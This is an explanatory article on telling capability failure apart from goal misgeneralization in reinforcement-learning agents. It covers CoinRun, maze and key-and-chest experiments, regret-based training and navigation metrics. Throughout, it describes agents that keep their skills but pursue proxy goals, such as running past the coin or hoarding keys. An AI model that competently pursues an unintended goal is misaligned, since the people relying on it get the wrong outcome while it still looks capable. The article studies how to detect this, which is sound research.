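# Measuring Retained Competence Separately from Goal Pursuit under Distribution Shift

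## Why a low score does not show what went wrong

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives numerical rewards for some of what it does, and gradually changes to collect more of them. Programs trained this way often do badly when conditions differ from those of training, and researchers usually report the damage as one number, the reward collected in the new conditions. The program may have lost the skills it had learned, which is called capability failure. Or its skills may be intact, but it uses them to pursue a goal the designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralization. Either failure can produce a low score, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

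### Agents, levels and a game about a coin

The agent is the program being trained, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the agent gets an observation, takes an action, and receives a reward (often zero) along with the next observation. The policy is the rule that picks the action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. In the video game experiments, the policy is a neural network that turns the screen's pixels into a probability for each possible move.

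Textbooks tend to treat an agent's reward and its goal as the same thing. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the reward signal defines the agent's goal, and in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. These definitions describe what designers want from training, but it is an assumption that the trained policy pursues the same goal. The game CoinRun shows how that assumption can fail.

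*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and the fixed and moving obstacles between them kill on contact. An episode ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) later included a harder version in Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games. This version has saws, pacing enemies and deadly chasms, a screen of 64 by 64 pixels and 15 possible actions. A program builds each level from a seed number, so researchers can generate as many levels as they like and keep some back for testing.

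The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Many studies discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ as

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

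where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. CoinRun experiments typically train with $\gamma = 0.999$. A coin worth 10 then contributes about 9.5 if the agent gets it after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500, which is the range an optimal agent needs, depending on the level. Procgen scores leave the discount out: each CoinRun level yields 10 or 0, and an average of 7 means that the agent got the coin in 70% of levels. The superscript $R$ in the formula matters more than it may seem to. The same behaviour can have a low return under one reward function and a high return under another.

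Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted CoinRun to test what goal an agent pursues. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects a batch of episodes, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. It gave a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. At test, the researchers placed the coin at a random reachable spot and did not train the network further.

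A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those at test. This shift is unusually simple because only the coin has moved, while the saws, the enemies and the physics have stayed the same. The agents mostly ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

### What could lie behind the number

Suppose that nobody had watched the agents play, and that all anyone had was a low average score at test.

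An agent may score low because it cannot move well in unfamiliar terrain. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on only 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but about 67% of new ones. The coin was at the far right in both sets, so heading for the coin meant heading for the far right, and the failures on new levels must have been deaths and time-outs. After training on 16,000 levels, agents with the better of two network designs solved about 98% of new ones. This suggests that agents trained on 100,000 levels would cope with new ones, but it does not prove it, because the Procgen version of the game is harder without the original's on-screen display of the character's speed.

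Alternatively, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, the agent might not recognize the coin in a new place because it has only encountered it at the end of a level. It would then run right because it had nothing else to pursue, and its behavior would look the same as that of an agent that recognizes the coin and ignores it.

An agent might also keep all its skill at clearing gaps and dodging saws but wander back and forth until time runs out. Or it might run quickly and skillfully to the wrong place. If it misses the coin in either case, it scores 0 on that level, the same as an agent that dies on the first saw.

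Judging whether a score is low requires a baseline, and a policy that provides one is called a reference policy. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with masked observations, and these still averaged 5 out of 10 on standard CoinRun, presumably by running right and jumping. An agent that can see and scores 6 has therefore closed only a fifth of the gap between the masked policies and a perfect score. The baseline must be measured again for levels with a randomly placed coin, because a masked policy will reach the coin at a different rate there.

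The same agent can fail in both ways. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot often demonstrates the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it. The agent avoided obstacles as well as before but kept collecting penalties, even though it observes its past rewards.

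In this environment, the follower's score is some evidence that it is still competent. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earns 0 or 1, but the follower ends far below zero, and being wrong that reliably takes skill. CoinRun scores can't provide this evidence because they never fall below 0.

### Goals and skills

The intended goal is the one the designers rewarded in training and want the agent to pursue at test, which in CoinRun is getting the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not at test, such as reaching the right-hand end. Usually more than one proxy goal fits the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues note that "go to the tall, left-facing wall" would fit what their agents did as well as "move right", and they ran further experiments to distinguish the two.

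The CoinRun agents score badly even though their reward function was correct in every training level. The coin was always in the same place in those levels, so the agents had no reason to prefer the coin to that place. This differs from cases where designers reward the wrong thing, in which the agent behaves badly but scores well.

Competence is skill that shows in an agent's behaviour, such as avoiding hazards and taking short routes, whatever goal it serves. Capability is what the agent could do if directed to, whether or not it does it unprompted. Shah and colleagues provisionally test for capability by checking whether the agent shows the skill after a little tuning. An agent that runs past the coin has shown competence at running and jumping, but this doesn't establish whether it has the capability to fetch a coin from a ledge in the middle of the level.

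Bad performance at test is a capability failure if it happens because the needed skills no longer work, and goal misgeneralization if it happens because working skills serve an unintended goal.

Papers distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure in slightly different ways. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent earn little reward while still acting in a goal-directed way. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the test setting, and they count the case as a capability failure if it is not. The runner that cannot recognize a displaced coin misgeneralizes its goal under the looser definition, but whether it does under the stricter one depends on how easily it could learn to see the coin. The stricter definition seems better for diagnosis because it separates agents that need a different goal from those that need better perception,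 but it is also harder to apply.

### Three requirements and what each one takes to check

Shah and colleagues hold their examples of goal misgeneralization to three requirements:

- **Misgeneralization.** The model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, with no extra training there.
- **Robust capabilities.** It has clear skills that it visibly keeps in the new setting.
- **Attributable goal.** There is some non-trivial task on which it scores near-optimally in the new setting. The goal that an observer assigns on this basis is the attributed goal.

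The ordinary score detects the bad behaviour if it is measured both in training and at test. The test score alone is not enough, because an agent that never learned to play also scores low at test, and only its low training score distinguishes it from an agent that learned to play but behaves badly at test.

Retained skill needs a measure that does not depend on where the agent is going, such as how often it dies. The return from the coin cannot measure this skill, because a very good runner and a very bad one can both miss the coin in every level.

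Attributing a goal to the agent requires a second reward function. In the notation above, $V^R$ is low when $R$ rewards getting the coin, so the experimenter looks for some other $R'$ under which the same behaviour is close to the best that any policy could do. $R'$ must also define a non-trivial task. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that any system, even a bottle cap, perfectly maximizes an objective that gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the system in fact does. The sphere agent with the flipped view would likewise do very well at "stay near the top of the map". If near-optimality on some task were the only test, every broken agent would pass it. Testing only for visible skill would also be too lax, because an agent that dodges every saw but goes nowhere would pass.

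Applied to CoinRun, the measurements sort the possible explanations like this:

| What is going on | Gets the coin | Avoids hazards | Reaches the end of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills have stopped working | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Skills work, no destination | Rarely | Usually | Rarely |
| Runs to the end, cannot recognize the coin | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| Runs to the end, recognizes the coin and passes it | Rarely | Usually | Usually |

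The bottom two rows are identical, so meeting all three requirements does not show whether an agent could have fetched the coin. Shah and colleagues' formal definition is stricter than their checklist here, because it requires the capabilities that the intended goal needs, which include more than dodging saws.

### Where the distinction came from

Paul Christiano distinguished benign from malign failures in 2018, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues still introduce the subject in his terms. A failure is benign when an agent meets a novel situation and does not behave capably, and malign when it behaves capably in pursuit of an unintended objective.

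Hubinger and colleagues described the second possibility in June 2019, writing that off the training distribution, a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the doors, or it may reliably go to the red objects. A footnote adds that it may also fail to generalize at all. They were considering networks that internally search for plans that score well on an explicit objective. The later experiments dropped that assumption, and the definitions given by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues do not require it.

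Two months later, Mikulik (2019), a co-author of the June report, proposed in *2-D Robustness* that robustness has two axes, capabilities and alignment. The term usually means a single quantity, how well a system keeps working in new conditions. Mikulik concluded that if a system has the wrong objective, it may be better for it to become totally confused than to stay competent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a mechanism for this in a policy that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of reward. A better model of the world will probably make the policy less incompetent, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make the policy better at achieving the wrong outcome.

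Mikulik conceded that the two axes had no obvious measurable counterparts. A commenter, William_S, suggested measuring capabilities by inferring from the agent's behaviour the reward function it seems to follow, training a new system on that function, and counting the training steps the new system needs to match the agent. The result would be only as good as the inferred reward function, but it would measure the agent's skill at the goal it appears to have, which test return on the intended goal cannot do.

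In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) announced the CoinRun result and three others from an AI Safety Camp project. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which also used the older term "objective robustness". The full paper appeared at ICML in 2022 and used the term "goal misgeneralization", taken from Shah and colleagues.

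Theorists have since used this distinction in proofs. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers two goals that share the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge sharply somewhere outside it. It shows that some robustly capable agent is then optimal in training but misgeneralizes its goal outside it, so a perfect training score cannot rule out such an agent.

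It is less clear whether the two axes are independent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recasts them, for agents that set their own targets, as competence at reaching a target and validity of the target. Such an agent has to judge whether a target is within reach before adopting it, and that judgement is itself a skill. If the agent judges badly, it may adopt a target it should have rejected, and the loss of skill then looks like a wrong goal.

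## Designing a test that separates the intended goal from a proxy

In training, pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy usually produce the same behaviour, so the experimenter has to build situations in which they produce different behaviour. The agent's skills must also remain as useful in those situations as they were in training. Otherwise, a low score could result from either pursuit of the proxy or skills that no longer work.

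### What to change and what to leave alone

The CoinRun test moves only the coin, but some tests change more than one thing. DistShift is a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a version in which the goal and the lava stay in place during training, with the goal in the top right corner, and both appear in new places at test. An agent that walks into the lava at test may be heading for the top right corner as before, or it may be following a memorized route that is no longer safe. Moving the goal and the lava in separate tests would show which. The agents in this study are decision trees, whose rules a person can read, and this helps resolve some of the ambiguity. Most experiments use neural networks, which are much harder to read.

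Making the task harder lowers the score and also weakens the evidence of retained competence. Suppose a mouse has learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in one corner, and the test both moves the cheese and doubles the width of the maze. The mouse may miss the cheese because it heads for the corner or because it gets lost. If it gets lost, it will also reach the corner less often, which leaves less evidence that it can still navigate.

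Holding the walls fixed means generating the training and test mazes by the same random procedure. The layouts can differ, because an agent trained this way should be able to cope with a new one. Hazards, controls and image quality should also be kept consistent between training and testing. An agent cannot pursue an object it cannot see on its screen, a problem that affected one of the best-known experiments in the area (the yellow gem and the red line, below).

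### Distinguishing levels and regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give these ideas a formal version. Their basic measure is regret, the gap between the return of a policy and the best return that any policy could get in the same level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires both goal-directed behaviour and low reward, but formally defines only the first. Regret supplies the missing definition by comparing the agent's return with the best achievable return. If an agent in a maze gets a return of 0, its regret is large when the best policy would get 1, but zero when walls block every route to the cheese.

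Write $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than some constant $C$ short of the best return on the intended goal. Training in a level that is not distinguishing never gives the agent an incentive to drop the proxy.

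For example, a mouse starts in the centre of a room that is five squares by five. The intended goal is to eat the cheese, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, four steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating the cheese on step $d$ is worth $0.9^{d-1}$.

| Where the cheese is | Best possible return | Return of a mouse that goes to the corner and stays | Regret |
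|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Bottom-right corner | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Diagonally next to the mouse, towards the top left | 0.90 | 0.90 or 0, depending on the route | 0 or 0.90 |
| Bottom-right corner, behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows make a good pair for a test. The cheese is four steps away in both, so the second level is no harder than the first, and only the direction differs. The third row would make a poor test because four of the six shortest routes to the corner run over the cheese, so a mouse that ignores cheese will often eat it anyway. In the last row no behaviour earns any reward, so the level can't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, even though the cheese is far from the corner.

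The definition requires only that at least one policy optimal for the proxy be bad for the intended goal. If walls cut off the corner instead of the cheese, every policy is equally good at the proxy, including one that goes straight to the cheese. The level still counts as distinguishing, but an experimenter would learn little from it about which goal the agent is pursuing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a stronger condition, under which two goals diverge substantially if, in some situation, every policy that is best for one is very bad for the other. Levels that meet this condition are the ones worth testing on.

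Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a distribution shift by the share of levels that are distinguishing, which rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ at deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and does the most harm when $\beta$ is close to 1.

When $\alpha$ is small, ordinary training may end at a policy that pursues the proxy. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a policy pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere. It gets the best possible return in the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average training return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, the proxy-pursuing policy could be that policy, and at deployment it can lose more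 than $\beta C$. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. A program puts a wall on each square with a probability of 25%. The mouse's network receives a stack of grids of zeros and ones instead of a picture. The grids mark the walls, the mouse and each kind of object, so nothing is too small to see.

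- **Cheese in the Corner.** The mouse gets a reward for eating the cheese. In non-distinguishing levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese lies on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. The proxy goal is to reach the dish. Touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the wrong one gets no second chance.
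- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal treats keys as valuable in themselves.

They varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. For ordinary training, they drew levels at random from this fixed mixture for 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, so $\beta$ was close to 1.

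In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced misgeneralizing agents until about 10% of training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. These thresholds are high. With 1% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner, the mouse still learns to go to the corner over 200 million training steps. CoinRun seems to need fewer distinguishing levels than Cheese in the Corner, since Langosco and colleagues got much better results by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels.

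The thresholds also depend on how the dish is represented and how long the agent trains. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, six grids mark the dish and only one marks the cheese, deliberately, to make the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the six grids to one, even ordinary training became fairly resistant to misgeneralization at small values of $\alpha$. Longer training also helped a little. With $\alpha$ at 0.1%, agents in the dish game gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, as expected from the argument about $\varepsilon$, but at lower values even 1,500 million steps were not enough to stop it.

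### Why proxy return is evidence of skill

A low return on distinguishing levels shows only that the mouse fails to get the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore scored the same policies in two other ways.

Intended return on non-distinguishing levels was high in both cheese games for every method and every $\alpha$, so all of these agents had learned to play. Proxy return on distinguishing levels gave the mouse a point for reaching the corner or the dish, depending on the game, though these points were never used in training. On these levels, proxy return was high where intended return was low, and fell as intended return rose.

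This second score is the main evidence that the agent has kept its skills, because it comes from the kind of level in which the agent fails. Even if the agent succeeds on non-distinguishing levels, something about the test levels might still break its skills. But a mouse that could no longer find its way around walls would miss the corner as well as the cheese, so if it reliably reaches the corner of a maze it has never seen, its route-finding must still work there.

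A high proxy return shows more skill in some games than in others. The corner never moves, so a mouse can reach it without locating any object, and its success doesn't show that it could find cheese elsewhere. Reaching the dish takes more skill because the dish moves. The mouse has to locate it and plan a route to it, which is most of what fetching the cheese requires. The remaining doubt is whether the network still uses the grid that marks the cheese. The evidence from Keys and Chests is weaker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a proxy reward hard to define there and instead reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels have only three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse is collecting too many.

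The test levels of Cheese in the Corner are also no harder to solve. Walls block every route to the cheese in about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels but only about 7% of the distinguishing levels used at test, because a corner is easier to seal off than an interior square. Blocked routes therefore cannot explain a drop in return at test. They do make a perfect score impossible, so the agents with $\alpha = 1$, which trained only on levels like those at test, give a more realistic ceiling.

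An average over 256 levels still doesn't show where the mouse succeeds. A mouse that gets the cheese half the time might succeed everywhere with a probability of one half, or always succeed in one half of the maze and never in the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 copies of a single level with the same walls and starting square, put the cheese in a different place in each, and coloured each square of the maze by the return the mouse got when the cheese was there. The area in which the mouse succeeded grew with a larger $\alpha$ or better training methods, though some agents still failed at some cheese positions.

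These maps are also the best-controlled comparison in the study, because only the position of the cheese differs between squares. They show that misgeneralization comes in degrees, since the same agent may pursue the cheese in part of a maze and ignore it in the rest. But each map covers only one wall layout and one training run, so little can be concluded from the exact positions where the agent ignores the cheese.

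### What regret-based training changed

Ordinary training can neglect the levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy because they are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods in which a second program, the adversary, picks training levels to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks more of those levels until ignoring the cheese is no longer a good strategy.

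In theory, this works for any value of $\alpha$. Some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ also has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the one at deployment. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

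Adversaries used in practice are weaker. Robust prioritized level replay stores high-regret levels it has already encountered. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels to produce additional useful ones. Both methods require the best possible return in a level. A practical version approximates this with the best return the agent has achieved there, and an idealized version computes the true maximum.

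In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization at $\alpha$ = 1%, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL with the true maximum prevented it in all three games at every positive $\alpha$, down to one level in 100,000. With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance, and the adversary therefore underestimates how much better the agent could do.

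These successes serve as a control. The successful agents had the same network design as those that misgeneralized and faced the same test levels, so the levels cannot have been too hard for such a network. This shows that a misgeneralizing agent could have learned to fetch the cheese, but not that it did.

In two of the games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a variant that failed, in which the adversary minimized the agent's return instead of maximizing its regret. For most values of $\alpha$ in Cheese in the Corner, the adversary filled about 80% of its store with levels where the cheese was unreachable, and the agents learned almost nothing. They scored badly on distinguishing levels, as misgeneralizing agents do, but their equally telling low scores on non-distinguishing levels showed that they lacked skill.

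### Corners, gems and keys

The three grid worlds are adaptations of earlier experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who used Procgen mazes that the agent sees as pictures.

In the first maze experiment, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training and in a random place at test. At test, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Like the CoinRun test, this separates a place from an object but leaves doubt about whether the agent can recognize the object anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at random spots within a region around the corner. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Because these agents had found cheese in many squares, there is less reason to doubt that they could recognize it elsewhere. Behaviour alone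 cannot remove that doubt, which is one reason researchers later examined the inside of a maze-solving network.

The second experiment removes location as a factor by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at a random spot in the maze. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

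This is misgeneralization if the designer meant to reward reaching lines, because the agent then has the wrong goal, but the agent is doing what it should if the designer meant to reward reaching yellow things. Both goals earn exactly the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favours either.

The experiment also had a flaw in its images, which the game shrinks from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent sees them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed this and found that in a sample of 100 levels, it made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so they consider the original result relatively weak. The result is probably still some evidence that the agent preferred the gem. An agent with no preference, which took whichever object it could see and otherwise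 chose at random, would reach the gem about 65% of the time, well short of 89%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in five-by-five mazes with clearly visible objects in pure colours and no dead ends. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. They measured skill separately by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for a random one. An agent heading for one object stepped on another by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

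Most agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original. But when the line was green, many preferred the line. A preference for colour over shape can't explain this difference, since neither red nor green is yellow. The cause is probably that images are stored as red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training favours neither. If it uses the green channel, a green line looks just like its old target and a red line is hard to make out.

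This explanation is incomplete. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for only about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Agents that had learned to find a red line, which appears in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

The replication shows that the experimenters' own description of the goal, "go to yellow things", looked right only because the test included no object that would contradict it. It also shows that a single trained agent is a poor sample. Of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

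In the third experiment, the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. This design separates the means (collecting keys) from the end (opening chests). In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Unlike in the other designs, the keys are useful in both settings, so the agent's mistake is collecting too many of them.

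That makes the result harder to score, because some detours for keys are sensible and the experimenter needs to know the best possible play to tell which are not. For each level in their version of the game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program to compare 21,600 collection orders. The number of chests the agent can open should also be the same in training and at test. Otherwise, a change in return may reflect only a change in how much reward is available. Their version allows three chests in both.

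The keys agent also made a mistake that looks more like poor perception than a wrong goal. The game shows the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those displayed keys while a chest remained unopened. A count of unopened chests would not distinguish this mistake from pursuing keys as a goal.

### A larger set of object choices

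*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) greatly extends the object-choice design. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Some were trained in two stages, usually with a different target in each. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Their program discards any maze with unreachable squares. Each square is 16 pixels wide in the image the agent receives, so lines do not vanish as they did in the earlier experiment.

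Shape tended to guide these agents more strongly than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young point to this type of network's known tendency to rely on shape. The clearer images may also matter, since an agent can hardly use a shape that it sees as a few pixels. The preference also varied with the target. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one that had learned to reach a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. There is therefore no general answer to whether colour or shape guides agents more strongly, and a test with one pair of objects is weak evidence about another pair.

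Most tests leave out proxies learned in earlier stages of training. In the two-stage agents, preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. An experimenter who looks for proxies only in the latest round of training could therefore miss the goal that the agent is pursuing.

Brown and Young also recorded a third outcome, in which the agent reaches neither object within 200 steps. Counting only which object the agent reaches first would drop these episodes and could make an agent that seldom reaches either object appear to have a clear preference. An agent may reach neither object because it lacks skill or because neither resembles anything it has learned to pursue. The design partly separates these explanations. Each object appears in 23 of the 276 pairings, so every agent met an object it had learned to reach in at least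 23 of them. If the agent reliably reaches that object in those mazes but reaches nothing in others, it can navigate, and its failures in the other mazes are more likely due to having no goal there.

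## Measuring navigation quality and efficiency

Brown and Young record which of two objects an agent reaches first, or that it reaches neither within 200 steps. An agent that walks straight to an object therefore counts the same as one that comes across it after wandering for 150 steps. This matters little when measuring what the agent prefers, but a great deal when measuring whether its skills survived the shift. Finer measures can distinguish these agents, but they take more work and are easier to misread.

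### Counting how episodes end

A CoinRun test level can end in four ways worth distinguishing: the agent gets the coin, reaches the far end without it, dies, or gets stuck on the way. An agent that keeps jumping at the far wall and one that gets stuck against a crate near the start both use up the 1,000 steps that Cobbe and colleagues allow per episode, and both score 0. The experimenter therefore has to log the character's position to tell these two outcomes apart.

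Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show one *CoinRun* agent failing to get the coin in two ways. In one level it jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. In another it stays on the left and never approaches the coin, which has monsters nearby. Whether an agent gets stuck can depend on its goal as well as its skill, so the second case may not be purely a capability failure. Another agent, which they had trained to fetch the coin, jumped straight to it, and touching it ended the level before the monsters arrived. An agent heading for the far end has to get past the monsters alive, which is harder.

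Langosco and colleagues used such counts to see how much variety in training it takes to change what an agent pursues. They trained agents on versions of CoinRun that put the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end.

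Misgeneralization became less common as the share of random coins rose, and most of the drop came with the first 2%. adamShimi, a commenter on the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, read the bar chart of the results as showing a fall to about a third of the original frequency. The effect was large for such a small incentive, since with 98% of coins still at the end, an agent that ignored coins and ran right would have lost at most 2% of its training reward. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by widening the range of coin positions. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

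The chart is much weaker evidence about skill. In the 2022 paper, the capability failures come from training levels and the goal misgeneralization from test levels. The two sets of bars are therefore shares of different episodes, and the capability bars give no information about whether the agents still dodged saws once the coin had moved. They show only that the agents had the skill to begin with. (The 2021 post and the paper's earlier version, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe both counts as coming from test levels, so anyone citing the chart should check which version they have.)

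adamShimi also asked why capability failures seemed to become more frequent as random coins became more common. One guess in the comment was that a few random coins teach the network that it must do more than run right before it is competent to do so. Another possibility is that fetching a coin from an awkward ledge is simply more dangerous than running past it. That would raise the death count without any loss of skill, and the chart cannot separate the two.

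To measure competence under the shift, an experimenter could count all four endings on the test levels and compare them with the counts on the same levels with the coin back at the far end. Generating both versions of a level from the same seed would make the coin's position the only difference. An agent that ignores the coin and has kept its skills should get past the same obstacles in both versions.

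### Getting past hazards

Even then, the death rates in the two versions could differ just because a displaced coin can end the episode early. Suppose an agent gets past each hazard with probability 0.95. In a level with ten hazards, it survives to the end about 60% of the time. If a coin lies in its path after the third hazard, it survives to reach the coin about 86% of the time. Its death rate falls from about 40% to 14%, even though its skill hasn't changed.

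A rate per hazard avoids this problem. The experimenter divides the number of saws, enemies and chasms the agent got past by the number it reached. This measure suits CoinRun because a collision kills the agent immediately, so there is no partial damage to score. The rate also does not depend on where the agent is going.

Small differences in this rate compound over many hazards. If the probability of surviving each hazard drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the probability of surviving ten drops from 60% to 35%. The rate should be reported alongside a measure of progress, since an agent that stands still on the left never dies. If the agent's destination has changed, the rate should also be broken down by type of hazard, because a route over high ledges may involve more chasms and fewer saws than a route along the ground.

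### Route length against the shortest route

In a maze without hazards, every policy survives, including a random one. What distinguishes a good navigator is the length of its route. Researchers who build robots and simulated agents that find their way through buildings have a standard score for this, called success weighted by path length, or SPL. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended it on behalf of a working group, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still describes it as a key metric. Over $N$ episodes,

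$$\mathrm{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}}\min\!\left(1,\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where the sum covers only the episodes in which the agent succeeds, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from its starting point to the goal in episode $i$, and $p_i$ is the length of the path it took. A failed episode therefore contributes 0. A successful one contributes the shortest length divided by the actual length, with a cap of 1 for cases in which the agent stops slightly short of the goal but close enough to count.

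Anderson and colleagues had a single known goal in mind. In a misgeneralization test, the experimenter can instead compute SPL once for each candidate target, using the same recorded behaviour each time. For example, suppose a mouse trained with cheese in the corner runs through four new mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Its scores for the corner are:

| Maze | Shortest route to the corner | Route taken | Contribution |
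|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 steps | 22 steps | 0.91 |
| B | 24 steps | 24 steps | 1.00 |
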